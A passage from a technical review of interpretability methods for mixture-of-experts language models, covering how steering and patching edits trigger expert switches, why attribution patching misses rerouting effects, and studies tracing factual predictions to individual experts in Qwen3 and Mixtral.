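An edit's total effect is the sum of its fixed-routing effect and its rerouting effect, because the rerouting effect is defined as the difference between the edited runs with free and fixed routing. Separating the two is useful because the fixed-routing effect changes smoothly as the edit gets stronger, while the rerouting effect is zero until an expert switches and then jumps.

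### When an edit swaps two experts

Suppose a router selects expert A but not expert B, and a researcher adds `αv` to the router's input `x`. The router is linear, so each score `s_i` becomes `s_i + α(w_i · v)`. The two experts tie when

`s_A + α(w_A · v) = s_B + α(w_B · v)`

Solving for `α` gives the strength at which B overtakes A:

`α* = (s_A − s_B) / ((w_B − w_A) · v)`

The numerator is A's lead, and the denominator is how much of that lead B gains per unit of strength. If the denominator is zero or negative, B never catches up. The denominator is always zero for directions outside the router's span. The first switch occurs at the smallest positive `α*` among all pairs of one selected and one unselected expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 8 × 120 = 960 such pairs per layer.

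The formula also works for an edit to the residual stream `h` instead of `x`, if the router has no biases and the researcher first converts `v` to the router's units. This conversion applies the normalization's learned multipliers to `v` and divides by the original size of `h`. If the router has biases, the tie also depends on the difference between the two biases and on how the edit changes the size of `h`.

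At the tie, A and B have the same score, so they also have the same gate weight, `g`. Replacing A's score with B's leaves the softmax total unchanged, so the other selected experts keep their weights. The only change in the layer's output is that `g · E_B(x)` takes the place of `g · E_A(x)`:

`jump = g · (E_B(x) − E_A(x))`

With biases that affect only selection, the two scores can differ at the swap, and the jump then also includes a change in weights.

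Ties between experts divide the router's input space into regions, each with its own expert set. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a randomly drifting state will almost surely leave its region at a point where exactly two experts tie. Points where three or more tie take up a negligible share of the space. It is therefore reasonable to analyse one expert swap at a time, although steering does not move the state at random and a strong edit can cross several boundaries in a row.

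A lemma in *ReMoE* (2026), a paper on running MoE models in limited memory, shows that an edit cannot change which experts are selected if it moves every expert's routing probability by less than half the gap between the last selected expert and the first unselected one. Under that condition, no unselected expert can overtake a selected one. The same argument works for scores. This safe range can be small. In tests on Granite-MoE-3B, *Variational Routing* (2026), a paper on calibrating MoE models, reports that expert selection became much less stable once the scale of random noise added to a layer's input reached 0.005.

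### A worked example

In a small example, the state is (1.0, 0.6) and a router selects one of two experts. Expert A's router direction is (1, 0) and expert B's is (0, 1), so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6. The router therefore selects A, which runs with a gate weight of 1. The logit difference is the state's second entry, plus 1 if A runs or minus 1 if B runs, so it starts at 0.6 + 1 = 1.6.

Steering along `v` = (0, 1) raises the second entry and therefore B's score. The router switches to B at a strength of (1.0 − 0.6) / 1 = 0.4, where the logit difference jumps by 1 × (−1 − 1) = −2.

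| Strength | Expert that runs | Effect with A kept in place | Rerouting effect | Effect under natural routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | B | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| 2.0 | B | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | B | +3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

Testing only a strength of 0.3 would suggest that `v` raises the logit difference and that its effect would be +0.5 at a strength of 0.5, but the actual effect there is −1.5. Testing only a strength of 2 would show no effect, although `v` influences the output both directly and through the router.

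The effects of edits also stop adding up. Steering by 0.3 gives +0.3 and steering by 0.2 gives +0.2, but doing both gives −1.5, because only the combined edit reaches the point where the router scores tie and the selected expert changes.

The derivative of the logit difference along `v` is 1 at every strength except 0.4, where it does not exist. Multiplying it by a strength of 0.5 gives an estimated effect of +0.5. Averaging the derivative over five, twenty or a thousand points between 0 and 0.5 before multiplying gives the same estimate, even though some of those points are past the switch and use expert B. In this example, both estimates equal the fixed-routing effect and include none of the rerouting effect.

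### Attribution patching and other derivative methods

Attribution patching is a straight-line approximation, so it makes errors in dense models too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of changing a value by `δ` as

`effect = ∇F · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder`

where `H` is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. They find that the error comes mainly from the response of later layers. The curvature at the patched component itself was a poor guide to the curvature of the whole network. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated.

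A correction to attribution patching computes the second-order term with one extra backward pass. For large changes, splitting the path into `K` steps and applying the correction at each shrinks the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the model had to pick the right one of two names in each sentence. For the five components with the largest effects, the error of plain attribution patching was 19.8% of the range of true effects. One corrected step reduced it to 8.4% and five steps to 3.5%.

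They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. A high score means the estimate for that component should be corrected. On GPT-2, correcting only the high-scoring components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

All of this assumes that the output varies smoothly along the whole path of the patch. Zhang and Wang tested only dense models, with up to 9 billion parameters. In the two-expert example, the second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The reliability score, which can detect curvature but not jumps, is therefore also zero, and it marks the estimate of +0.5 as entirely trustworthy when the true effect is −1.5.

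For a path with switches, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give the full accounting:

`total change = sum of smooth changes between switches + sum of jumps at switches`

Smaller steps give a better estimate of the smooth changes but do not capture the jumps. Recomputing the routing at each step does not capture them either, because it gives the slope of the output under the new experts but not the difference in output between the old experts and the new ones.

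Derivatives with respect to the router's scores have the same gap. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out how the next-token loss `C` changes with the score of expert `j`, for routers that take the softmax over the selected scores:

`∂C/∂s_j = g_j · ∇C · (E_j(x) − f(x)) if j is selected, and 0 otherwise`

For a selected expert, the derivative compares its output with the layer's current mixture `f(x)`. The calculation doesn't include the outputs of unselected experts, so in Qwen3-30B-A3B the derivative is zero for 120 of the 128 experts, even if selecting one of them would change the prediction substantially.

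Whether attribution patching accounts for a layer's own expert switches depends on where the patch goes. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs use different experts at layer 20. If the researcher patches that layer's output, the change `δ` already includes the difference between the two expert sets, so the estimate misses only the switches in later layers. If the researcher patches the residual stream just before layer 20, the estimate also misses the switch at layer 20.

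Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much routing matters for a related method, integrated gradients. This method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline (here, embeddings of all zeros) to the real text and adds up the derivatives along the way. For a smooth function, the contributions of all the input entries sum to the total change in the output. Nguyen calculated how far the sum fell short or overshot on OLMoE over 60 questions, as a share of the true change:

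| Points along the path | Routing recomputed at each point | Expert sets fixed, gate weights free |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With recomputed routing, the gap was 56% at 20 points, so it rose and fell as the number of points increased. With fixed sets it shrank steadily, and at 200 points it was smaller than with recomputed routing on 57 of the 60 questions. Short trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral also showed a large, erratic gap with recomputed routing, but fixing the sets did not make it small, so switching is not the only source of error. The path also starts from an input unlike any text, so it probably crosses more boundaries than a patch between two similar prompts would.

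The scores can be useful even when the gap is large. Nguyen deleted tokens from OLMoE's input in order of their attribution, and for 91% of targets this damaged the prediction more than deleting them in random order. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking did on this test. Attribution patching may likewise remain useful for choosing which patches to run, even if its estimates of the size of their effects are wrong.

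Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, suggest actually running a few of the patches, which includes any rerouting, and using the errors found there to adjust the other estimates. But the adjustment relies on each component's error being similar from prompt to prompt, which they illustrate on GPT-2, a dense model. Errors from routing switches may be less regular, because each prompt's state is a different distance from a tie between experts.

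Another option is to remove the jumps from the model. Tran Huu and colleagues let experts just below the cut-off run with a weight that fades in gradually, which runs an extra half an expert per token on average. In a small language model, this lowered test perplexity from 35.5 to 34.4. Each jump becomes a steep but continuous change, so a derivative taken before the change begins would still miss it, but derivatives sampled along the path could now detect it.

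### Predicting the switch

Xu and colleagues tried to estimate the rerouting effect directly. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B the same 158 multiple-choice questions from three hard benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam). At the last token of the prompt, they replaced one selected expert with an unselected one at one, two or three of layers 27, 31 and 35 in Qwen and layers 17, 21 and 25 in Gemma, counting from 0. The removed expert ranked first, fourth or eighth by score, and its replacement was one of the 16 highest-scoring unselected experts. The model recomputed the gate weights, and all other layers routed normally. They measured the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival in the unedited run.

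Their predictor takes the following steps:

1. Run the unedited model once, and record every router's scores and the outputs of its candidate experts, including those it did not select. Compute derivatives that link each layer's output to the scores of later routers and to the final logit difference.
2. Make the replacement at the edited layer and calculate how its gate weights change.
3. Use the recorded outputs and derivatives to estimate how this shifts the scores at each later router.
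4. Go through the later routers in order, add the estimated shift to the recorded scores and apply the router's own top-k rule. If a new expert comes in, its recorded output causes a further shift in the layers after it.
5. Add up the effects of all these changes on the logit difference.

At each router, they subtract the part of the change in gate weights that the derivatives already account for, so as not to count it twice. They carry out steps 2 to 5 once with natural routing in later layers (`S_natural`) and once with the original expert sets but free gate weights (`S_fixed`). The difference between the two estimates the rerouting effect, and they add it to Zhang and Wang's second-order estimate:

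`predicted effect = second-order estimate + S_natural − S_fixed`

The two-expert example shows this, although its edit is a steering vector. At a strength of 0.5, the second-order estimate is +0.5. The predicted scores are 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, so the top-1 rule selects B. Based on the recorded outputs, removing A and adding B each contribute −1, so `S_natural` is −2. Keeping A in place changes nothing, so `S_fixed` is 0 and the prediction is −1.5. This is exactly right because these experts' outputs don't depend on the state. In a real model they do, and the method uses outputs recorded before the edit, so large edits should be harder to predict.

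Xu and colleagues did not fit the predictor to any measured effects. They compared it with the five-step version of Zhang and Wang's method, which recomputes the routing at every step. The errors below are average absolute errors, in logits, over the same 13 replacements per question:

| Model | Benchmark | Average size of the true effect | Error, five-step derivatives | Error, full predictor | Reduction |
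|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6 | SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0768 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47% |
| Gemma 4 | SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.2757 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22% |

On Qwen, the derivative method's error was roughly half the size of the effects it was meant to predict. The new predictor's weakest result is in the last row, where it did better on 36 of 50 questions and the gain was only about 1.5 times its standard error.

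The predictor also did better at picking out the most important edits. On 24 of the questions, Xu and colleagues measured 32 combinations of two or three replacements and used each method to pick the five with the largest effects. On Qwen, the five-step method found 63% of the true top five and the predictor found 79%. On Gemma the figures were 78% and 83%, a difference about as large as its standard error. Measuring each single replacement and adding the results found 69% on Qwen and 77% on Gemma. So even exact measurements of single edits do not fully predict the effects of their combinations, as in the two-expert example, although ordinary curvature can also contribute to the gap.

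### How much of the effect is rerouting?

To check that switches caused the errors, Xu and colleagues ran the 32 combinations again with the later layers' expert sets fixed and their gate weights free:

| | Qwen3.6, natural | Qwen3.6, fixed sets | Gemma 4, natural | Gemma 4, fixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of five-step derivatives | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Average size of the true effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |

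With fixed sets, the derivative method became almost exact, and its error fell on every question. The effects kept 91% of their natural size on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. Using more derivatives made much less difference. On eight combinations per question, increasing the steps from five to twenty reduced the error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen and from 0.1152 to 0.1134 on Gemma.

The 91% figure for Qwen compares average effect sizes, so it does not mean that rerouting accounts for only 9% of the effect, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading it this way. Suppose two edits each have a fixed-routing effect of +1, and rerouting adds 0.5 to one and subtracts 0.5 from the other. The average size is still 1, even though rerouting has changed each effect by half. Something similar happened in Qwen, where the average gap between an edit's natural and fixed-routing effects was 0.0583, more than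 half the average effect. In Gemma, the gap was 0.1233, or about 31% of the average effect.

These gaps are also close to the five-step derivative method's errors under natural routing (0.0553 and 0.1215). A method that estimated the fixed-routing effect perfectly and ignored rerouting would have errors of exactly 0.0583 and 0.1233. The five-step method therefore seems to estimate the fixed-routing effect, even when the researcher wants the natural-routing effect. On these tests, rerouting had little influence on the average size of the effects, but it changed individual effects substantially and caused nearly all of the estimate's error.

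On Qwen, at least one later layer changed its expert set in 91.5% of the combinations, and an average of 3.2 layers changed. On Gemma, the figures were 83.5% and 2.3 layers.

Xu and colleagues edited only the last token of the prompt. Attention passes information forwards, so an edit there can reroute only that token. An edit to an earlier token could reroute every token after it, which might make the rerouting effect larger. They also looked only at expert replacements in three layers and at one pair of answer tokens, so the results give little evidence about steering or longer generated text.

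The predictor does not currently save time. On Qwen it took about 67 seconds to prepare each prompt and another 44 seconds to evaluate the 32 combinations, while running all 32 edits took 2.3 seconds. Unlike attribution patching, it needs a separate second-derivative calculation for every edit. For now, it is mainly useful as evidence about where the error comes from.

Its advantage also shrinks at lower numerical precision. The main results use 32-bit numbers. In earlier measurements with the 16-bit format that most researchers use, it reduced the error on MMLU-Pro by only 6% on Qwen (from 0.1281 to 0.1199) and 14% on Gemma (from 0.1631 to 0.1396).

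Rounding a model's weights is an edit that can reroute tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on training language models with reinforcement learning, compares 16-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The top expert changed for 31% of tokens, and at least one of the eight selected experts changed for 87%. The router had the same weights in both copies, so the differences came from rounding errors in the hidden state that reached it. For the same reason, *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) treats the error from changed expert sets as a separate term, which a full-precision router does not remove. A clean run and a patched run should therefore use the same precision, or some of the measured effect will come from rounding.

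### Which question each design answers

Nguyen argues that an attribution score has no meaning until the researcher specifies what it holds fixed. The same is true of an intervention in an MoE model. Published experiments treat the router in four ways:

| Design | What happens to routing after the edit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural routing | Routers choose again and recompute the gate weights | What does this edit do to the model as it normally runs? |
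| Fixed sets, free weights | The same experts run, but their weights respond to the edit | What would the edit do if no expert switched? |
| Fixed sets and weights | The same experts run with their original weights | What would the edit do if the router ignored it completely? |
| Forced replacement | The researcher chooses the experts | What would the output be if other experts processed this token? |

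The two fixed designs differ even when no expert is close to switching. Suppose two selected experts have scores of 2 and 1, and an edit moves both scores to 1.5. If the weights are free to change, they go from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.5 each, which can change the layer's output considerably. If the weights are fixed, the measured effect excludes that change. When Lu and colleagues measure a single expert's contribution by removing it, they likewise neither replace the expert nor rescale the remaining weights.

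Both fixed designs also create a situation that never occurs in normal use. In the two-expert example, a strength of 3 gives the state (1.0, 3.6), which the router would always send to B, but fixed routing sends it to A. The result helps separate causes but does not describe the model's normal behavior.

How much of an effect is attributed to rerouting also depends on the order in which the researcher separates the parts. Gu (2026) showed this in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* with four runs of OLMoE. The first run was normal, and the second was disturbed by a simulated 4-bit version of the model's KV cache, the stored attention data for earlier tokens. The third run used the disturbed model with the normal run's expert sets and gate weights, and the fourth used the normal model with the disturbed run's sets and weights.

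In Gu's study, giving the disturbed model its original routing back removed about 31% of the damage to its predictions (95% interval 20% to 41%). In a repeat measurement, it removed 23%, or 0.0175 of a total rise in loss of 0.0757, while putting the disturbed routing into the normal model raised the loss by only 0.0092, or 12% of the total. The shares differ because the wrong experts did more harm when the states they received were also damaged. If the rerouting effect is defined as the natural-routing effect minus the fixed-routing effect, it includes this interaction, so it gives the larger figure here. The study is a single-author pilot on 96 stretches of text, but a second model, Qwen1.5-MoE, gave a similar share of 29%.

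Forced replacement tests what a layer could do with other experts. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, tried 32 alternative expert sets for each token, drawn at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts with higher scores favoured. For the 7% of tokens that were hardest for the model, the router's own set gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the best alternative gave it 61%. The router's set was the best of the 33 in only 0.8% of these cases, against 3% by chance. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router chooses badly on difficult tokens.

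The comparison is somewhat unfair to the router, because the best alternative was picked after seeing how each one did. The 0.8% may also arise because the alternatives are random variations around the router's set, and the centre of a group is seldom its best member. Consistent with this, the router's set was in the top ten 37% of the time, more often than the 30% expected by chance. The test shows that other experts in the same layer can change a hard prediction a great deal, but it does not show that any edit to the state would make the router select them.

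A researcher who forces an expert into the computation must also choose its gate weight, and no choice is neutral. If the weights are recomputed from the router's scores, an expert with a low score contributes very little. For example, suppose a router selects experts with scores of 2 and 1, and the researcher replaces the second with an expert whose score is −3. The replacement's weight is 0.007, so the output changes mainly because the original expert is missing. Xu and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues reduce this problem by using only high-scoring replacements. Athmaram and colleagues instead force an expert in by adding a fixed bonus to its score. This leaves the state unedited, but it raises the expert's weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that naturally ranks first. The effect they measure therefore depends on both which expert they force in and its unusually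 large weight.

Router scores alone can be used to tell that a token is close to switching experts, but not what the switch will do. Gu used the gap between the last selected expert and the first unselected one to predict which tokens would switch, with moderate success (AUC 0.77). The same gap was no better than chance at predicting whether a switch would raise or lower the loss (AUC 0.49). In DeepSeekMoE 16B, the harmful switches added 0.204 to the loss and the helpful ones subtracted 0.182, so most of the effect cancelled out in the average. The gap predicts switches better than their effects because the intervention strength at which expert B replaces expert A depends only on router scores and directions. The effect of the swap depends on `E_B(x) − E_A(x)`, and the model doesn't compute `E_B(x)` unless expert B runs.

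## Can patching trace a prediction to one expert?

Activation patching usually replaces the output of a whole block. If restoring an MoE layer's clean output in the corrupted run puts "Paris" back ahead of "Rome", the layer matters. But that output is a sum over several experts, and the patch replaces the whole sum. Suppose experts A and B ran in the clean run, and B and C ran in the corrupted run. With `u_i` for expert `i`'s output times its gate weight, the patch adds

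`clean output − corrupted output = u_A(clean) + [u_B(clean) − u_B(corrupted)] − u_C(corrupted)`

If the patch raises the logit difference by 2, the whole gain could come from adding A or from removing C, or each change could contribute part of it. Each change might also have little effect alone, because later layers respond only to the combination. The block patch gives +2 in all of these cases.

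### Restoring one expert's contribution

To separate these cases, Lu and colleagues patched the terms of the sum one at a time. They used CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 facts, each with a true and a false answer. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true answer is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan". They kept a fact only if both answers were single tokens, the model preferred the true one by at least 1 logit, and noise on the subject's tokens reduced that lead by at least 0.5. They checked facts in random order until they had 256 for each model, which took 390 facts for the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 581 for Mixtral.

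The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and store each MoE layer's output at the last token. Then add noise to the subject's embeddings and run it again.
2. Repeat the noisy run once per layer, each time restoring that layer's clean output at the last token. The gain in logit difference is the layer's rescue.
3. At the layer with the largest average rescue, compute each expert's contribution in both runs, as the layer's output minus its output with that expert switched off.
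4. Add one expert's clean contribution minus its noisy contribution, `δ_e = u_e(clean) − u_e(noisy)`, to the layer's output in the noisy run, and measure the rescue again.

If the router selected an expert in only one of the two runs, that expert's contribution in the other run is zero. Switching an expert off in step 3 does not bring in a replacement or change the other gate weights. The result therefore describes the expert's contribution under the routing that occurred, not what the model would do if the router could not select that expert. Routing is fixed in the patched layer, but the paper does not describe freezing the routers in later layers, so a patch can presumably still change the routing there.

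Lu and colleagues split the facts into 128 discovery cases and 128 validation cases. They chose the layer and the expert on the discovery cases, then measured both on the validation cases. Measuring on the discovery cases would have made the results look too good, because even if all 48 layers had equal true effects, one would score highest by chance. They also considered only experts that ran in at least 64 discovery cases, since an expert that ran in only two could have a high average by luck.

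### One expert in Qwen3

On Qwen3, the discovery cases pointed to layer 44 (of 48, counting from 0) and expert 69. On the validation cases, restoring the layer raised the logit difference by 0.901, and restoring only expert 69's contribution raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% as much.

The second figure would mean little if any expert in the layer could achieve it, so Lu and colleagues compared expert 69 with several controls:

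| Control | What it rules out | Rescue by expert 69 | Rescue by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other experts that ran on the same prompt | Any active expert would do | 0.463 | 0.063 |
| The active expert with the closest gate weight | The expert just has a high gate weight | 0.513 | 0.054 |
| The same pair, with the longer patch shortened to match | The expert just adds a longer vector | 0.239 | 0.051 |
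| Expert 69's own patch from a different fact | Any clean contribution from this expert would help | 0.463 | −0.032 |

The controls that match gate weight and length cover the 116 validation cases in which expert 69 was active in the clean run. The other controls cover all 128 cases.

Lu and colleagues are right that gate weight does not explain the expert's advantage. They conclude the same about patch length, but length explains a good part of the advantage, since matching the lengths reduced it from 0.459 to 0.188. A long output vector is part of what the expert contributes, though, so the equal-length comparison is better read as a test of direction, and expert 69's direction is still much more useful than the control's. The patch from another fact is the most informative control because it shows that the vector carries something about this particular fact.

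Most of the gain came from raising the true answer's logit (+0.394) rather than lowering the false one's (−0.069). Expert 69 ranked first under all 25 combinations of data split and minimum frequency, and in all five tests that left out whole types of fact during selection. With looser filters, which produced 241 new validation cases, its advantage over other active experts was 0.380, close to the original 0.400.

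The other half of the layer's effect seems to be spread thinly across the seven other experts that run alongside expert 69. Their average rescue is 0.063, which would add up to about 0.44 across the seven, close to the missing amount. Expert 69 had the largest rescue of the eight in 53 of the 115 cases that allowed a ranking, so another expert had a larger rescue in more than half of them.

All of these effects are small compared with the damage from the noise, which reduced the logit difference by 5.7 on average. Restoring layer 44 recovered about 16% of that loss, and restoring expert 69 recovered about 8%. Patching the expert never made the true answer the model's top prediction. The study patched only the last token at one late layer, so it did not test most of the steps by which information about the subject leads to the answer. Expert 69 may help turn information that has already reached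 the last token into an answer, but Lu and colleagues do not say that it stores the facts.

The effect also depended strongly on the type of fact. The average rescue was 1.39 for where a person worked, 1.24 for the region a place belongs to and 1.07 for its country, but only 0.02 for an artist's genre and 0.04 for an athlete's position. Each average is rough because it comes from five to seven prompts. Still, the pattern suggests that the expert helps more with places than with facts in general, and the overall average of 0.463 depends on how many questions about places the sample contains.

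### A pair of experts in Mixtral

On Mixtral, the same procedure chose layer 19 and expert 6. Layer 19's rescue on the validation cases was 0.457, about half of Qwen3's. Layer 21 did slightly better (0.496), so the useful region seems to be a band of middle layers. Expert 6's rescue was only 0.099, which was 0.175 less than the rescue from a randomly chosen active expert. Mixtral selects two experts per token, so whenever expert 6 ran, the random choice was the other selected expert.

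About 70% of this shortfall comes from the 45 of 128 cases in which the router did not select expert 6 in the clean run. In the other 83 cases, expert 6 trailed its partner by only 0.081, or 0.062 with equal lengths. It is fairer to say that expert 6 was no better than its partner than to say that it was much worse.

Fewer experts could also qualify under the selection rule on Mixtral. Mixtral selects two experts per prompt, so the 128 discovery cases contain 256 selections. Expert 6 accounted for 91 of them, so at most two other experts could have reached the minimum of 64. On Qwen3, which selects eight experts per prompt, up to 14 others could have qualified. The Mixtral test therefore compared a few frequently used experts, and it can't rule out that some Mixtral expert has a specific role.

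Lu and colleagues then patched both of the experts selected in the clean run. The pair's rescue was 0.461, about the same as the whole layer's 0.457. They present this as a check on the arithmetic, since the selected experts make up the layer's output. Patching every expert that ran in either run should match the layer patch exactly, because the changes in those experts' outputs add up to the change in the layer's output. It gave a rescue of 0.490. Rounding may explain the gap, and its size gives some idea of how precise these numbers are.

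The clean pair beat the average of eight random pairs by 0.303, but this is a weak test of whether the pair is special. Where both runs used the same two experts, 15 of the 27 alternative pairs contain neither of them, so patching those pairs has no effect. A stricter comparison used only the 70 cases in which the noise had changed the expert set, and drew pairs only from experts active in at least one of the two runs. The clean pair beat the average of these pairs by 0.176 (p = 0.005).

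The result for the pair doesn't show that the two experts work together. One expert might produce nearly all of the rescue on some prompts, and the other might do so on the rest. The pair would then beat other pairs and no single expert would stand out on average, which is what Lu and colleagues found. To test for cooperation, a researcher would need to compare the two experts' separate rescues with their joint rescue on each prompt.

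### Why the two models might differ

A single expert matters more in Qwen3 than in Mixtral, even though Qwen3 divides each token's processing among eight experts and Mixtral between two. Lu and colleagues suggest that the number of experts available matters more than the number selected. Each of Qwen3's 128 experts per layer can specialize narrowly, while Mixtral's eight have to cover everything between them. The researchers also mention differences in training, such as the penalty for uneven use of experts and the order of the training data.

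Another possible cause is how Mixtral's experts were initialized. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tentatively infer that Mistral AI may have started all eight as copies of the feed-forward block in its dense model. The copies might have stayed similar, in which case it would matter little which one a token went to.

Results from two models can't distinguish between these explanations, because Qwen3 and Mixtral differ in all of these respects. The models were also tested on different facts, because the filters depend on each model's tokenizer and answers, and at different depths (layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3, near the output, and layer 19 of 32 in Mixtral, in the middle). Even showing a correlation between the number of experts and specificity would require more than two models. Lu and colleagues accept this and treat the results as two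 case studies. They also have no dense model for comparison, so it remains unknown whether a similar-sized group of neurons in a dense block would show the same specificity.

### Scores that measure something else

Li and colleagues (the 2025 group, not the one that traced router scores) had already studied how experts handle facts in Mixtral, OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, which has a shared expert and selects 4 of 60 routed ones. Their importance score resembles a logit lens. They take the state `u` just before the MoE layer, add one expert's weighted output, and decode both versions into words:

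`score = log p(answer | u + g_i · E_i) − log p(answer | u)`

The score measures how much the expert's output raises the answer's log-probability in a reading taken at that layer. The later layers don't run, so the score misses any use they make of that output, which Lu and colleagues' rescue includes. The score also compares the answer with all other words, while the rescue compares only two answers. An expert that only suppresses a third word would therefore raise the score but leave the rescue at zero.

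From these scores they conclude that MoE models are 37% more efficient per layer than dense ones. To get this figure, they added up the gains from all feed-forward or MoE layers and divided by the number of layers. But if attention gains are included, the total for the whole network is the final log-probability of the answer minus the initial one, because each gain starts where the last one ended. These totals are similar for the six models, between 9.2 and 10.6, while the models' depths range from 16 to 32 layers. A shallower model will therefore tend to look more efficient per layer, whether or not it has experts. OLMoE, with 16 layers, has the best score, although its total gain from MoE layers is the lowest in the comparison.

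In a more useful part of the study, the researchers blocked the experts that the router had selected most often for each type of fact and measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. An MRR of 1 means that the correct answer always came first, and a model that always ranks it second scores 0.5.

| Type of fact | Model | Intact | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
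|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| | OLMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Mixtral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colour of a fruit's inside | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| | OLMoE | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Mixtral | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Birthplace | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| | OLMoE | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
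| | Mixtral | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Blocking the single most-used expert rarely did much damage. Li and colleagues argue that a deep model with a shared expert better withstands the loss of experts. Their summary reports a "76% drop" for OLMoE, but their table shows a fall to 0.76, a drop of 24%. On capitals, Qwen1.5-MoE lost 44%, more than OLMoE, although OLMoE lost more on the other two types of fact shown here. Li and colleagues did not block randomly chosen experts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from these particular experts.

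Lu and colleagues did not find one important expert in Mixtral, which fits with the model's resilience. But the agreement is loose, because the two studies used different facts and measured different things. Blocking an expert lets other experts take its place, which the fixed-routing patch is designed to prevent.

In the same study, 75 of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE belonged to the shared expert, although it has only as many neurons (5,632) as the four selected routed experts combined. Yet the shared expert alone put the right answer in the top ten for only 3% of questions, and the highest-ranked routed experts alone did so for none. Together they did so for 82%, compared with 85% for the full model. Since neither part is enough on its own, it makes little sense to ask which of them holds the facts. The highest-ranked routed expert also varies by token and layer, so the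 term doesn't refer to one fixed component.

### Restoring an expert and removing one

According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), restoring a component in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer, and damaging it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when experts duplicate each other. Suppose either of two experts alone can push "Paris" ahead of "Rome". Restoring either one recovers the answer, but removing either one leaves the answer unchanged because the other is still there.

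Removing most of the active experts from a single early or middle layer seems to do little harm. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the highest-weighted active experts from single layers of OLMoE. In the layers tested from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, which lowers the probability of the correct token by at most about 8%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. In the early layers, almost any method of ranking experts would therefore look as good as any other, because removing the experts it ranks lowest would do almost no harm.

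Removing one expert can have a large effect on a prediction. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), switching off one expert in layer 6 reduced the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was among the largest effects the study found, so removing most other experts will have less effect.

The importance of the highest-weighted expert also varies by model and layer. Tian and colleagues replaced either that expert or all the other selected experts together and compared the increases in loss. Replacing the top expert increased loss more in all three layers they tested in each of DeepSeekMoE 16B and Mixtral, and in layer 4 of OLMoE. In OLMoE's layers 8 and 16, replacing the others increased loss more.

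*SHAPE* (2026) decides which experts to delete by approximating their Shapley values, which can also divide credit in such cases. An expert's Shapley value averages how much it adds over all the groups of other experts it could join. In the example with two duplicate experts, each would get half the credit. Eight selected experts form 256 possible groups, so a researcher could compute exact Shapley values for one token in one layer with 256 runs. Doing this across layers would take far more runs, because the number of groups doubles with each additional expert.

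Effects from different layers do not add up exactly either. When Xu and colleagues predicted the combined effect of two or three expert replacements by adding up their separately measured effects, the average error was 45% of the average effect on Qwen3.6 and 23% on Gemma 4. Dividing a prediction into shares for individual experts is therefore an approximation, even when each share was measured by intervention.

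### Experts the router did not select

All the methods so far assign credit only to experts that ran. In Lu and colleagues' study, the patch is zero by definition for any expert that the router selected in neither run. Counterfactual routing makes the model use other experts to test whether the selected ones were needed or even a good choice.
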